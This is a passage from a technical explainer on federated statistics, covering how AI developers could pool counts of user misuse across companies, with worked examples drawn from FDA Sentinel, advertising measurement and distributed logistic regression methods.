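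The other reason is that one person can produce many events. If every misuser in the example produced exactly five, the 1,310 events would come from 262 people, and the standard error would be 2.2 times as large. To allow for this, each developer can send a third number, the sum of the squared event counts of its accounts. The analyst adds these sums across developers and uses the square root of the total in place of √Y.

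### Adding a prior

A small developer may find no events. The formula above then gives a standard error of zero, which greatly understates the uncertainty. A Bayesian estimate avoids this by starting from a prior, a distribution that describes which rates were plausible before anyone saw the counts.

The usual model treats y_j as a Poisson variable, the standard distribution for counts of rare independent events, with mean n_j × θ, where θ is the rate. The prior for θ is a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, which acts like α earlier events in β earlier conversations. After the developers send their counts, the updated distribution is another gamma:

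θ ~ Gamma(α + y_1 + … + y_K, β + n_1 + … + n_K)

With a weak prior of one event in 10,000 conversations, the estimate for the three developers is 1,311 in 13.06 million, which still rounds to 1.0 in 10,000. The prior matters more for a small developer on its own. If C had found no events in its 50,000 conversations, its estimate would be 1 in 60,000, with a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.5 in 10,000. The coordinating body should add the prior once, at the end, because if each developer added it before sending its counts, the total would include three imaginary events instead of one.

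Rijhwani (2026), in *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events*, applied this model to complications from devices that remove blood clots through a catheter. The data were 8,617 public reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Keyword rules sorted 6,491 of them into five types of complication, such as a torn vessel or a broken device. Rijhwani divided the reports among eight simulated sites, one for each of seven manufacturers and one for all the others. Each site contributed an event count and an exposure for each type of complication.

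Rijhwani's measure of exposure was weak. The reports don't show how many procedures doctors performed, so the paper used the number of years each manufacturer's reports spanned. A manufacturer that sells more devices will have more events per year even if its devices are equally safe, so the paper presents its results as relative orderings, not as risks. Published totals of banned accounts likewise don't show how much the AI systems were used. AI developers could avoid this problem because they know how many conversations they served.

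Rijhwani also reports that summed counts predicted held-out reports far better than five methods based on gradients. This is weak evidence against gradients, because Rijhwani had not tuned those methods and they never moved from their starting values. The study released a random twentieth of the data in each of 200 rounds, so each report entered the total about ten times on average. The estimated rates stayed unbiased because events and exposure grew together, but their distributions would be much too narrow without a correction. To avoid the same double counting, developers that resend a corrected month should replace the old counts rather than add to them.

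### Tables and standardised rates

The same addition works for every cell of a table. If each developer sends counts of events and conversations by language, product and month, the summed counts give the pooled rate for, say, API use in Spanish in March. Such a table can also replace the raw logs in a logistic regression whose features are all categorical. In the earlier example with new and old accounts, four numbers (12 events in 200 conversations and 8 in 800) were enough to find the best fit exactly.

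Hospitals already exchange tables like this. *Cumulus* describes a network in which four hospitals and a regional health information exchange each compute and share counts for every combination of the study variables. No central body can query the patient records. From the counts, researchers can calculate prevalence, odds ratios, relative risks and chi-square tests, which check whether two variables are associated. The combinations matter because an analyst could not recover the rate for Spanish API use from one table by language and another by product.

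Tables also allow fairer comparisons between developers. In the example, B's rate is 7.5 times A's. Suppose both developers split their counts by product as follows, with rates per 10,000 in brackets.

| | Consumer chat | API | Overall rate | Standardised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 190 in 9.5 million (0.2) | 210 in 0.5 million (4.2) | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Developer B | 30 in 1 million (0.3) | 870 in 2 million (4.35) | 3.0 | 1.11 |

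Within each product the two developers are quite similar. B's overall rate is much higher mainly because two-thirds of its conversations come through the API, compared with a twentieth of A's. Standardisation removes this difference by applying each developer's rates to a common mix of use. If w_c is the share of category c in the common mix, and y_jc and n_jc are developer j's counts in that category, then

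standardised rate of developer j = sum over c of w_c × y_jc/n_jc

The last column uses a mix of 80% consumer chat and 20% API. For A, this gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 4.2 = 1.00. The remaining gap of 0.11 could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.08.

The standardised rates depend on the chosen mix. They would be 2.2 and 2.3 with equal shares of both products, so the developers should fix the mix before they see the results. A ministry should use the pooled rate of 1.0 to estimate how much misuse occurs and the standardised rates to compare safeguards. C would be hard to include in that comparison because its ten events are too few to split by product.

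### Linear models

Addition also works for some models with continuous features. Suppose the developers want to know how a severity score b, which reviewers give to each conversation, changes with the age x of the account. The straight line that fits best has the slope

(N × Σxb − Σx × Σb) / (N × Σx² − (Σx)²)

where Σ means a sum over all conversations. Each developer can compute its own part of these sums and send five numbers: its n_j and its sums of x, b, x² and xb. After adding them up, the analyst gets the same line as from the raw logs.

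Alsulaimawi (2026), in *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression*, sets out the general version, for linear models with a penalty on large coefficients. With d features, each site sends a table G of the sums of products between features, and a list h of the sums of products between each feature and the outcome. The analyst adds these up and computes

w = (G + σI)⁻¹ h

where w is the list of coefficients, σ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The result equals the pooled fit for any division of the data, however different the sites are. If a site drops out, the result is still exact for the data of those that remain. A model with 30 features requires 495 numbers from each site, and one with 1,000 features requires about half a million.

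The proof applies only to models that minimise squared errors. You can fit such a model to a yes-or-no outcome like misuse, but for rare events it easily predicts probabilities below zero, so it suits severity scores better than misuse rates.

### How the FDA uses returned counts

The FDA uses local counts to answer safety questions about medical products. A 2007 law required the agency to actively monitor products on the market, so it set up Sentinel, a network of health insurers and health systems. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, these data partners keep their records behind their own firewalls. The FDA sends a study design to an operations centre, which writes the analysis code and sends it to the partners. They run the code on their own data and return the results, normally as summaries, and the centre adds them up. Partners release person-level data only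 when a question specifically requires them, and without direct identifiers.

A study of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, shows the process. The FDA had found a published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with one of these drugs (Sentinel Initiative, *Beta Blockers & Hypoglycemia*). It wanted to know how often this happened in children. *Beta-blocker-associated Hypoglycemia in Pediatric Patients* (Mohamoud, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across five data partners, low blood sugar followed 1,178 of 262,099 new courses of treatment between 2008 and early 2023.

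The study divided cases by time at risk, because some children took the drugs for much longer than others. The rate was 1.35 cases per 100 patient-years, with a 95% interval from 1.27 to 1.43. Applying the simple formula for rare events to the 1,178 cases gives the same interval. The rate was 2.64 for children under six, 0.72 for ages 6 to 11, and 1.09 for ages 12 to 17. Published counts also let readers check the results. Mohamoud and colleagues describe the 1,178 cases as 1.3% of treatment courses, but their own figures give 0.45%.

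These rates alone can't show that the drugs caused the low blood sugar, because the study had no comparison group. The FDA combined them with voluntary reports, published cases and calls to poison centres, and then approved new warnings on the drugs' labels. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) lists this among 11 new safety signals that the agency evaluated with Sentinel in those three years.

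Sentinel's partners do much of the work before they send any counts. Each one converts its records to a common data model, a shared format with the same tables and codes, and runs software that checks more than 900 parameters. AI developers have no equivalent for their logs. Even with a common data model, Sentinel's partners can't answer every question, because insurance claims lack many clinical details. AI developers would have the same problem with a question that depends on users' intentions or permissions if no developer records them.

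Sentinel's reporting rules may also interest companies that fear unfavourable comparisons. The operations centre usually gives the FDA each partner's results as well as the total, mostly without naming the partners. But if there were only three or four large AI developers, readers could probably identify each one from the size of its denominator.

### People who use several services

Adding up local counts gives too high a total when the counts are of people and the same person appears in several logs. In the beta-blocker study, the numbers of children using each of the six drugs add up to 246,320, but the total for all the drugs together is 244,266, presumably because some children took more than one.

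Between organisations, the overlap can be much larger. The Sentinel Initiative lists 541.5 million "unique" patient identifiers for 2000 to 2025, far more than the population of the United States, and notes that people who change health plans may have several. *Assessing the impact of privacy-preserving record linkage on record overlap* (Marsolo, Kiernan and colleagues, 2022) measured the overlap in PCORnet, another American research network. The network's 61 databases held 170 million patient records belonging to about 139 million people, so adding up the databases overstated the number of patients by 23%. For patients seen in 2018 and 2019 alone, the excess was 11%, because people have less time to change providers in two years than in ten.

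A rate per conversation mostly avoids double counting, because a conversation normally takes place on one service. But if one company serves another's model, both may log the same conversation. Double counting is more likely with a rate per person, because one person can use several services. Suppose developer A finds 300 distinct misusers, B finds 500 and C finds 8. The total number of people could be anything from 500, if everyone on the shorter lists is also on B's, to 808, if nobody is on more than one list. If 100 people misused both A and B and there is no other overlap, the total is 708.

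Adding up local counts can also count people twice in the denominator. Suppose A has 2 million users, B has 1 million and C has 10,000. Addition gives 808 misusers among 3.01 million users, or 2.7 in 10,000. If 600,000 people use both A and B, the true figure is 708 among 2.41 million, or 2.9 in 10,000. Addition gives too low a rate here because ordinary users are more likely than misusers to use more than one service. If misusers were more likely to do so, addition would give too high a rate.

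To find the overlap in PCORnet, each site turned combinations of name, sex, date of birth and other details into encrypted codes that nobody can reverse. One institution compared the codes, and another received the medical data. Linking the records removed duplicates and also filled gaps. When Marsolo and colleagues added insurance claims to hospital records, the prevalence of every condition and test they examined rose by 63% to 173%, because each source had missed care that the other recorded. A developer's records of a misuser may be just as incomplete. If the rule defines a misuser as someone with three violations, a person with two at developer A and one at developer B counts only after the developers link their records.

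AI developers could match users by email address or phone number, but exchanging ordinary hashes (scrambled codes) of these would be risky because anyone with a list of addresses could hash them all and see which ones match. Private set intersection is a cryptographic protocol that avoids this problem. It lets several parties find the entries their lists share, or only how many they share, and learn nothing else.

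To count distinct misusers, the developers need the size of the union of their lists. They can get it by adding the number of people on A's list, the number on B's list but not A's, and the number on C's list but not A's or B's. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a protocol for membership conditions like these in *Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing*. For each entry, every party gets one share of a secret number. The shares add up to zero if the entry meets the condition and to a random number if it doesn't. The parties shuffle the entries before combining the shares, so they can count the zeros to learn how many entries qualify without learning which ones.

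For five parties with about a million entries each, computing the full union took 13.2 seconds, excluding a preparation phase, and the version that reveals only the union's size performs almost identically. Lists of a few hundred misusers would be easy to process. The protocol protects the lists even if some parties collude, as long as every party follows its steps.

The denominator may include hundreds of millions of users, and for lists of that size sketches are cheaper. A sketch is a compact summary of a list, from which an analyst can estimate the number of distinct entries. In a simple version, each developer keeps a row of 1,000 empty boxes and uses the same hash function to assign each user to a box. A person who uses both A and B lands in the same box at both, so when the developers overlay their rows, that person still fills only one. Some boxes will hold several people, but the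 analyst can correct for this. If a share f of m boxes is full, the estimated number of people is

−m × ln(1 − f)

With the 708 misusers from the example, about 507 of the 1,000 boxes would be full, and the formula gives 707.

Advertisers use this approach to count how many people saw a campaign across several competing platforms. In *Multiparty Reach and Frequency Histogram*, Ghazi, Kreuter and colleagues (2022) designed a sketch for internet-sized audiences in which some boxes fill much faster than others. With about 100,000 boxes, the standard error stayed within 2.5% even after they added noise for privacy. They also encrypt the sketches, because someone who knows a person's identifier can look up that person's box in an ordinary sketch, and an empty box proves the person is not on the list. Combining sketches from 20 publishers with 10 million users each took about 73 minutes of processor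 time.

Even with encryption, participants may infer something about individuals from the final count, as *An Effective and Differentially Private Protocol for Secure Distributed Cardinality Estimation* (2023) points out, which is why such systems add noise. Sketches are too coarse to find rare misusers in a full user list. A 2.5% error on 2.41 million users is about 60,000 people, many times the number of misusers. The developers would do better to use the exact protocol for the misusers and sketches for all users.

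Competitors take part in such counts when their customers demand it. ISBA's *Origin Cross-Media Measurement*, from the British advertisers' association, describes a service, now available to all UK advertisers, that counts the people an advertising campaign reached across Google, Meta and television, without counting anyone twice. Misuse is harder to count this way because the methods count distinct identifiers, and misusers have more reason than ad viewers to use several.

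### Questions that need a joint model

Counts become impractical when the developers want to know how misuse varies with many account features at once. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether an account is new, paid or connected through a VPN, have more than a million combinations. The three developers have only 1,310 events between them, so nearly all cells of the table would be empty. A logistic regression needs just 21 parameters for the same features, but short sums can't replace the raw logs in fitting it. Its total loss is

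Σ ln(1 + exp(θ·x)) − θ·Σxy

where x is a conversation's list of features, θ·x is its log-odds of misuse under the model, and y is 1 for misuse and 0 otherwise. The developers can add up Σxy in advance, as in a linear model. The other part depends on each conversation's full combination of features, and it changes in a different way for every value of θ.

Sentinel reached the same limit. *A Query Workflow Design to Perform Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis* describes software for fitting linear, logistic and Cox models (Cox models analyse the time until an event) across the 18 data partners Sentinel had at the time. This is more complex than adding up counts, and *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks* warns that human mistakes, mismatched software versions or firewalls can stop such an analysis or bias its results, even when the mathematics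 is sound.

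## Fitting a joint model by averaging local fits once

The three developers can't learn how misuse varies with twenty account features at once by adding up counts. The simplest alternative is for each developer to fit the logistic regression to its own logs and send the coefficients to a coordinating centre, which averages them. This method is one-shot because each developer sends its coefficients once and never has to wait for the others.

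When the model has only a few yes-or-no features, sharing counts is still better than averaging local fits, because counts give the pooled fit exactly. *Federated Learning with Incomplete Data* (2026) used counts in a study of pleural infection, which affects the lining around the lungs. Johns Hopkins University and the University of North Carolina each sent the number of patients in each of eight groups, defined by sex, albumin level and death within 90 days. The coordinating site fitted the logistic model from those 16 counts.

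### Local fits and their weights

Take the earlier model, in which x is 1 for a new account and 0 for an old one:

log-odds of misuse = θ_0 + θ_1 x

The developers first agree on what counts as misuse and what counts as a new account. Each developer then fits θ_0 and θ_1 by minimising the loss over its own conversations. It sends both estimates, usually with their variances, to the centre, which computes a weighted average of each across developers.

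The local fit takes little computation, even for a very large log. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved that when events are rare, the precision of the coefficients depends on the number of events and hardly at all on the number of records. A developer can therefore keep every event and only a sample of the harmless conversations. Developer B could use its 900 events and a random 1% of its 3 million harmless conversations, and lose only a few per cent of its precision. It would then add ln(0.01), or −4.6, to θ_0 to correct for the sampling.

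Suppose the three developers' events divide as follows (the numbers are again invented).

| Developer | Events from new accounts | Events from old accounts | θ_1 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 in 1 million | 240 in 9 million | 1.79 | 0.10 |
| B | 500 in 0.6 million | 400 in 2.4 million | 1.61 | 0.07 |
| C | 2 in 5,000 | 8 in 45,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The odds of misuse are 6 times higher for new accounts at A, 5 times at B and 2.25 times at C. The centre can weight these estimates in three ways.

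| Weights | Average θ_1 | Odds ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.40 | 4.1 | 0.27 |
| Number of conversations | 1.75 | 5.7 | 0.08 |
| Inverse of the variance | 1.66 | 5.3 | 0.06 |

Equal weights let C's ten events count as much as B's 900. Weights based on size give A more than three-quarters of the total weight, although B has more events. Inverse-variance weights do best here. A model fitted to all the raw logs, with a separate θ_0 for each developer, would also give 1.66.

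Weighting by number of conversations was right for the overall misuse rate because the developers' rates differ. The effect of a new account may well be the same everywhere, in which case all three developers are estimating the same number and the most precise estimate should get the most weight. If the effect differs between developers, random-effects averaging is more suitable. The developers should still use counts for the overall rate. Averaging their log-odds, even weighted by size, would give 0.64 in 10,000, well below the pooled rate of 1.0, because averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean.

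With many features, the coefficients' errors are correlated, and the Hessian takes the place of the inverse variance. Let θ̂_j be developer j's list of coefficients and H_j the Hessian of its total loss. The weighted average is

θ̄ = (H_1 + … + H_K)⁻¹ (H_1 θ̂_1 + … + H_K θ̂_K)

For a model with 20 features, each developer sends 21 coefficients and 231 distinct entries of the Hessian, or 252 numbers in all.

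### Why the average can match the pooled fit

Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, worked out how accurate the equal-weight average is. In their setting, K sites each hold n records from the same distribution, so N = Kn. They proved that the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true coefficients, is at most of the order

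1/N + 1/n²

The first term is the error the pooled fit would also have, and the second is the error added by splitting the data. Because N = Kn, the second term is smaller than the first as long as there are fewer sites than records per site.

The two terms come from variance and bias. One site's fit has a variance of order 1/n. The sites' random errors are independent and partly cancel, so averaging divides the variance by K, which gives 1/N. The bias of a local fit is of order 1/n and is the same at every site, so averaging does not reduce it, and its square is of order 1/n². Rosenblatt and Nadler (2015), in *On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning*, calculated that the average has K times the bias of the pooled fit, apart from smaller terms. In their simulations, averaging was only slightly less accurate than the pooled fit for linear models but could be much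 less accurate for non-linear models, which include logistic regression.

The proof also requires the curvature of the loss to change smoothly, as it does in logistic regression. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial loss whose curvature jumps at one point, and for that loss the average is hardly better than a single site's fit. The theory also assumes that the records are split evenly and at random across sites, but developers' logs differ in size and are not random samples from one pool.

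### A correction from a second, smaller fit

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to reduce the bias without another exchange. Each site draws a random share r of its own records, fits the model again to this subsample, and sends both sets of coefficients. The centre averages each set and computes

(θ̄_full − r × θ̄_sub)/(1 − r)

Bias is inversely proportional to the number of records, so with r = 0.25 the subsample fits have four times the bias of the full fits. Subtracting a quarter of their average from the full average therefore cancels the bias, and dividing the result by 1 − r restores the scale. The error falls to the order of 1/N + 1/n³, although the correction adds some variance. When the researchers simulated a linear model whose local fits had no bias, the corrected average was slightly worse than the simple one.

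They tested both versions on 235,582,879 records from Tencent's search engine, soso.com, using a logistic regression with 741,725 features to predict whether a user had clicked on an advertisement. They split the training data into as many as 128 parts, each with about 1.5 million records. With few parts, both averages predicted held-out clicks about as well as a model trained on all the data in sequence. With more parts, the simple average got worse, while the corrected one stayed much more accurate. At 128 parts, the corrected average still predicted better than a standard training method that had gone through the full data twice.

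This is encouraging for large logs, but the researchers created the parts by randomly dividing one company's data. They also evaluated only the predictions, because they had no exact pooled fit to compare the coefficients with. A joint misuse model can predict well even if it misestimates the effect of an account being new.

### When events are rare

With five developers and a million conversations each, there are far fewer sites than records per site, but the bound guarantees an almost perfect average only if its constants are also small. The constant in the second term grows as the curvature of the loss shrinks. In the one-parameter model, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the misuse rate, so it is about equal to p when misuse is rare. If 5 conversations in a million are misuse, the curvature is 50,000 times smaller than at a rate of 50%.

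The bias itself is easy to derive. The observed share y/n scatters around the true rate p with variance p(1 − p)/n, and the developer converts it to log-odds, f(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). In a Taylor expansion of f around p, the first-order term averages to zero. The second-order term leaves half the second derivative times the variance. The second derivative is (2p − 1)/(p²(1 − p)²), so

bias ≈ (p − 0.5)/(np(1 − p))

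R-bloggers' *Bias Adjustment for Rare Events Logistic Regression in R* gives the same formula and credits it to Gary King and Langche Zeng. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, warned that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events. When p is small, the formula is close to −1/(2np), and np is the expected number of events:

bias ≈ −1/(2 × expected events)

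The bias is negative because a count below its expected value changes the log-odds more than a count above it by the same amount. If a site's expected count is 5, observing 3 events lowers its estimated log-odds by 0.51, while observing 7 raises them by only 0.34.

At five expected events per site, the bias is −0.1, so the average gives a rate about 10% too low. At 500, the bias is −0.001. With five sites, the standard error of the average is about 0.2 at five events per site and 0.02 at 500, so the bias falls from half the standard error to a twentieth of it. In general, the squared bias is smaller than the variance if the number of sites is less than four times the expected number of events per site. For misuse, the condition on K therefore depends on events rather than conversations, and a developer with 50,000 conversations but five events is a very small site.

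In *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, Li, Zhu and Wang (2023) proved a general version for models with several features. The average matches the pooled fit only if the number of sites is small compared with the square root of the total number of events. In one simulation, they split 10,000 records across 17 computers, with roughly 50 events on each. The average bias of the five coefficients was 0.055, almost as large as their standard error of 0.067. The one-parameter formula gives a bias of only 0.01 for 50 events, so a model with more features can need many more events per site.

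Li and colleagues solved this by copying every event to every computer and dividing only the harmless records, with weights to restore the balance. The total error then fell from 0.088 to 0.066, close to the pooled fit's 0.061. AI developers can't do this, because they would have to exchange the raw logs of misuse. The subsampling correction also works poorly when events are rare. At a site with five events, a subsample of a quarter of the records contains 1.25 events on average and has a 24% chance of containing none.

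Weighting by precision doesn't remove the bias either. In an invented example, five developers with a million conversations each find 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 events. The pooled rate is 5.00 per million. Averaging the log-odds with equal weights gives 4.54. The variance of a log-odds is about one divided by the number of events, so inverse-variance weights are larger for the developers that happened to find more events, and the result is 5.44.

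### Sites with no events

If a developer finds no events, its average loss in the one-parameter model is ln(1 + exp(θ)). This loss keeps falling as θ decreases, so no finite θ minimises it, and the software stops at an arbitrary, very negative number. An equal-weight average that included this number would be meaningless.

A single feature can cause the same problem, which statisticians call separation. Suppose that each of 20 features is present in 10% of developer C's conversations and is unrelated to misuse. The chance that none of C's ten events has a given feature is 0.9^10, or 35%, so about seven of the 20 coefficients would have no finite estimate.

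Medical researchers often face this problem. *Combining Cox Regressions Across a Heterogeneous Distributed Research Network Facing Small and Zero Counts* (Schuemie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of two epilepsy drugs that covered ten databases and more than 300 million patients. Only 125 people developed the side effect during treatment, and several databases had no cases. Analysts usually leave out sites with no cases, which can bias the result. For example, if the expected count at every site is one event, about 37% of sites will have none. Averaging the log-odds of the remaining sites would then give a rate about 42% too high.

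Schuemie and colleagues suggest that each site send its loss at 1,000 values of the treatment effect, instead of only the value with the lowest loss. The centre then adds up these curves. A site without events has no best value, but its curve still shows which values are implausible. Across 540 simulated settings, the usual method became more biased as the treatment groups became more unequal in size, while the summed curves remained essentially unbiased. This works well for one coefficient, but a grid with only ten values for each of 21 coefficients would have 10^21 points.

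Another option is to add a penalty for extreme coefficients to the loss. Statistical Horizons' *logistic regression for rare events* recommends this for separation and notes that it takes almost no extra computing time. In the one-parameter model, David Firth's 1993 version is equivalent to adding half an event and half a harmless conversation. If C had found nothing in its 50,000 conversations, its estimate would be 0.1 in 10,000. The half event also cancels most of the bias of −1/(2 × expected events). But at a site with very few events, the estimates for 21 coefficients would mainly reflect the penalty, so the centre should not give them the same weight as B's.

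### Bayesian federated inference

A penalty has the same effect as a prior, and if each developer adds its own, the joint result contains the prior several times. Bayesian federated inference corrects for this. Pazira (2026), in *BFI*, describes a software package for the method, which fits linear, logistic and survival models. Each site uses a normal prior centred on zero and sends its coefficients θ̂_j, the precision Λ_j of its prior (the inverse of the prior's variance), and the curvature A_j of its loss including the prior. The centre chooses a prior precision Λ for the joint fit and computes

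A = A_1 + … + A_K + Λ − (Λ_1 + … + Λ_K)

θ̄ = A⁻¹ (A_1 θ̂_1 + … + A_K θ̂_K)

The first line removes the local priors from the curvature and adds the joint prior once. The inverse of A also gives the variances of the joint coefficients. The package can keep a separate θ_0 for each site, which the three developers would need because their overall rates differ.

A prior centred on zero log-odds, which correspond to a misuse rate of 50%, pulls the estimate of a rare rate upwards. With the package's default precision of 1, C's ten events in 50,000 conversations would give a local estimate of 3.6 in 10,000 instead of 2.0. If C were the only site and the joint prior were very weak, the centre's formula would lower this to 2.3. With a precision of 0.01, the local estimate would be 2.02, and a site with no events would still get a finite estimate.

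### Adding a third-order term

With weak priors, Bayesian federated inference is almost the same as the Hessian-weighted average, so in the example with 25 events it would also give about 5.44 per million. The error arises because the method replaces each site's loss with a quadratic curve, which is symmetric around its lowest point, whereas the true loss for a rare event rises more steeply towards high rates than towards low ones.

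*An Accurate and Privacy-Preserving Single-Communication Federated Inference Algorithm* (Montagnani, Coolen and Jonker, 2026) adds the third derivatives of each site's loss, which describe this asymmetry. The centre adds up the cubic curves and solves for the point where the slope is zero. In the example, this gives 5.05 per million, much closer to the pooled 5.00. Each developer still sends its summary only once.

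The researchers tested the method with data on 371 trauma patients from three hospitals. They fitted a logistic model of death on age, sex and two measures of injury, simulated new outcomes from it, and assigned the patients to hospitals at random. They repeated this 1,000 times and measured the mean squared distance between the method's estimates and the pooled coefficients. They also divided the patients among up to 12 small centres, and tried adding a second exchange.

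| Method | Three hospitals | Twelve small centres |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian-weighted average | 0.0125 | 0.2285 |
| Third-order method | 0.0034 | 0.1592 |
| Hessian-weighted average and a second exchange | 0.0002 | 0.0328 |
| Third-order method and a second exchange | 0.0000 | 0.0073 |

About 30% of the patients died, so death was not rare. But a centre with 20 patients would have had only about six deaths, which makes the test relevant to small developers. The third-order method cut the error by almost three-quarters with three centres, but only 30% with twelve.

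With small samples, the third-order estimate was occasionally far from the pooled one. Montagnani and colleagues therefore suggest using the Hessian-weighted average instead when the third-order estimate falls outside that average's 95% interval. With twelve centres, this reduced the error from 0.1592 to 0.1353. The method needs a finite local estimate to start from, so a site with no events would have to use a penalty or a prior. For a model with 20 features, the third derivatives add 1,771 distinct numbers to the 252 that each developer already sends.

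### One more exchange

A second exchange does more to reduce the error, as the table shows. Huang and Huo (2015), in *A Distributed One-Step Estimator*, designed a simple version:

1. Each site fits its own model, and the centre averages the coefficients to get θ̄.
2. The centre sends θ̄ back to the sites.
3. Each site computes the gradient and Hessian of its own loss at θ̄ and returns them.
4. The centre averages these into a gradient g and a Hessian H, and computes θ̄ − H⁻¹g.

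The last step is the same as one step of the search that would fit the pooled logs, because all the sites evaluate their gradients and Hessians at the same point. If the sites differ in size, the centre weights each site by its number of records. In the example with 25 events, the last step moves the equal-weight estimate from 4.54 to 5.02 per million.

Huang and Huo proved that the one-step estimator's mean squared error is of the order 1/N + 1/n⁴, compared with 1/N + 1/n² for the simple average. They tested both on 131,072 simulated records with 100 features. With 64 sites, the mean squared error was 0.322 for the simple average, 0.025 for the one-step estimator and 0.023 for the pooled fit. With 128 sites, each site had only 1,024 records from which to estimate 100 coefficients. The error rose to 1.796 for the simple average and to 0.151 for the one-step estimator, more than six times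 that of the pooled fit. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A review of distributed statistical inference* that repeating the step would improve the estimate further, but each repetition requires sending a new Hessian, which is a large amount of data when a model has many features.

Huang and Huo's proof works for any starting estimate that is already about as close to the truth as the pooled fit would be, not just the average of all the sites' fits. A and B could therefore produce the first estimate, and C could join in the second exchange without ever fitting its own model.

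This also works for sites with no events, because their gradients and Hessians at θ̄ are finite. If a sixth developer in the example had a million conversations and no events, the pooled rate would be 4.17 per million, and one step from the other five developers' average of 4.54 would give 4.18. For a model with 20 features, the second exchange adds 252 numbers, bringing the total to 504, a quarter of what the third-order method requires. Surrogate losses reduce the total further, because only the lead site needs to compute a Hessian.

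## Correcting a local model with everyone's gradients

A second exchange brings an average of local fits very close to the pooled fit, but every developer must send a Hessian. Jordan, Lee and Yang (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Distributed Statistical Inference*, showed that gradients alone can be enough. One developer, the lead site, uses its own raw logs to work out the curvature of the loss. The others send only the gradient of their loss at an agreed starting estimate.

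### Deriving the surrogate loss

Let L_N(θ) be the average loss over all N records and L_1(θ) the lead site's own average loss. The developers want the θ that minimises L_N, which none of them can compute alone. Around a starting estimate θ̄, a Taylor expansion gives

L_N(θ) = L_N(θ̄) + ∇L_N(θ̄)·(θ − θ̄) + higher-order terms of L_N

where ∇ stands for the gradient. The first term is a constant, so it doesn't affect where the minimum lies. The second needs the gradient of the pooled loss, which the developers can compute exactly by averaging their own gradients. For the model with 20 features, this takes 21 numbers from each developer, far fewer than the Hessian and third derivatives that the higher-order terms would require.

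Jordan and colleagues therefore keep the pooled gradient and replace all the higher-order terms with those of the lead site. The lead site doesn't have to calculate them one by one. Together they are what remains of its loss after subtracting the constant and linear terms:

L_1(θ) − L_1(θ̄) − ∇L_1(θ̄)·(θ − θ̄)

Putting this into the expansion and dropping the constants gives the surrogate loss:

L̃(θ) = L_1(θ) − θ·(∇L_1(θ̄) − ∇L_N(θ̄))

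This is the lead site's own loss with a tilt added, so that its slope at θ̄ equals the slope of the pooled loss. The largest part of the error is

½ (θ − θ̄)ᵀ(H_1 − H_N)(θ − θ̄)

where H_1 and H_N are the two Hessians at θ̄. The error is small if the starting estimate is good or if the lead site's loss curves like everyone's.

If θ̄ is already the pooled fit, the pooled gradient at θ̄ is zero, so the surrogate has its minimum there. If repeated rounds converge, they therefore converge to the pooled fit. The developers can also check any proposed estimate by computing their gradients at it and taking the weighted average, which is zero only at the pooled fit.

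### What the developers exchange

One round has four steps:

1. The lead site sends θ̄ to the other developers.
2. Each developer j computes the gradient of its own average loss at θ̄ and returns it with its number of records n_j.
3. The lead site averages these gradients and its own.
4. The lead site minimises L̃ on its own logs and sends out the result, either as the final estimate or as the θ̄ of the next round.

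Jordan and colleagues assume that all sites are the same size and take a plain average. AI developers differ greatly in size, so the lead site should use

∇L_N(θ̄) = (n_1/N) ∇L_1(θ̄) + … + (n_K/N) ∇L_K(θ̄)

The simplest starting estimate is the lead site's own fit. The average of all the local fits is usually better, but it takes another exchange. *An efficient and accurate distributed learning algorithm*, which uses surrogate losses for hospital data, starts from this average. It still counts as "one-shot" in that literature because the sites communicate exactly twice, without iterating.

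The lead site can also replace the full minimisation with a single step, θ̄ − H_1⁻¹ ∇L_N(θ̄). This is the one-step estimator of Huang and Huo with the lead site's Hessian in place of the average Hessian. Jordan and colleagues proved error bounds of the same form for the full minimisation and the single step.

### A model with only an intercept

In the one-parameter model, where θ is the log-odds of misuse for all conversations alike, the lead site's loss is

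L_1(θ) = ln(1 + exp(θ)) − r_1 θ

where r_1 = y_1/n_1 is its own misuse rate. Let p̄ be the rate that corresponds to θ̄, and r the pooled rate. The lead site's gradient at θ̄ is p̄ − r_1 and the pooled gradient is p̄ − r, so the difference between them is r − r_1. The surrogate loss is then

L̃(θ) = ln(1 + exp(θ)) − r_1 θ − (r − r_1)θ = ln(1 + exp(θ)) − rθ

This is the pooled loss, so one round gives the exact pooled rate from any starting estimate, even if the lead site's own rate is unusual.

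Suppose that C, the smallest of the three developers in the earlier example, leads and starts from its own rate of 2.0 in 10,000. At that rate, the gradients are 1.6 in 10,000 for A, −1.0 for B and zero for C. Their average, weighted by numbers of conversations, is 0.996, so the surrogate has its minimum at 2.0 − 0.996 = 1.004 in 10,000. This is the pooled rate, 1,310 events in 13.05 million conversations. With equal weights, C would get 1.8 in 10,000, the unweighted average of the three rates.

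The result is exact because a site's events affect only the linear part of its loss, which the gradients correct. The curvature is p(1 − p), which depends on θ and not on the outcomes. In a logistic regression with features, the lead site's events likewise cancel out of the surrogate, except for their share of the pooled gradient. A developer with no events could therefore lead if the starting estimate came from the others. An agency with a representative set of unlabelled conversations could also lead if it recorded the same features.

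The single-step version is less accurate here because it treats the curvature as constant. From C's starting rate, it gives 1.2 in 10,000 after one round, 1.02 after two and 1.00 after three.

### Adding a feature

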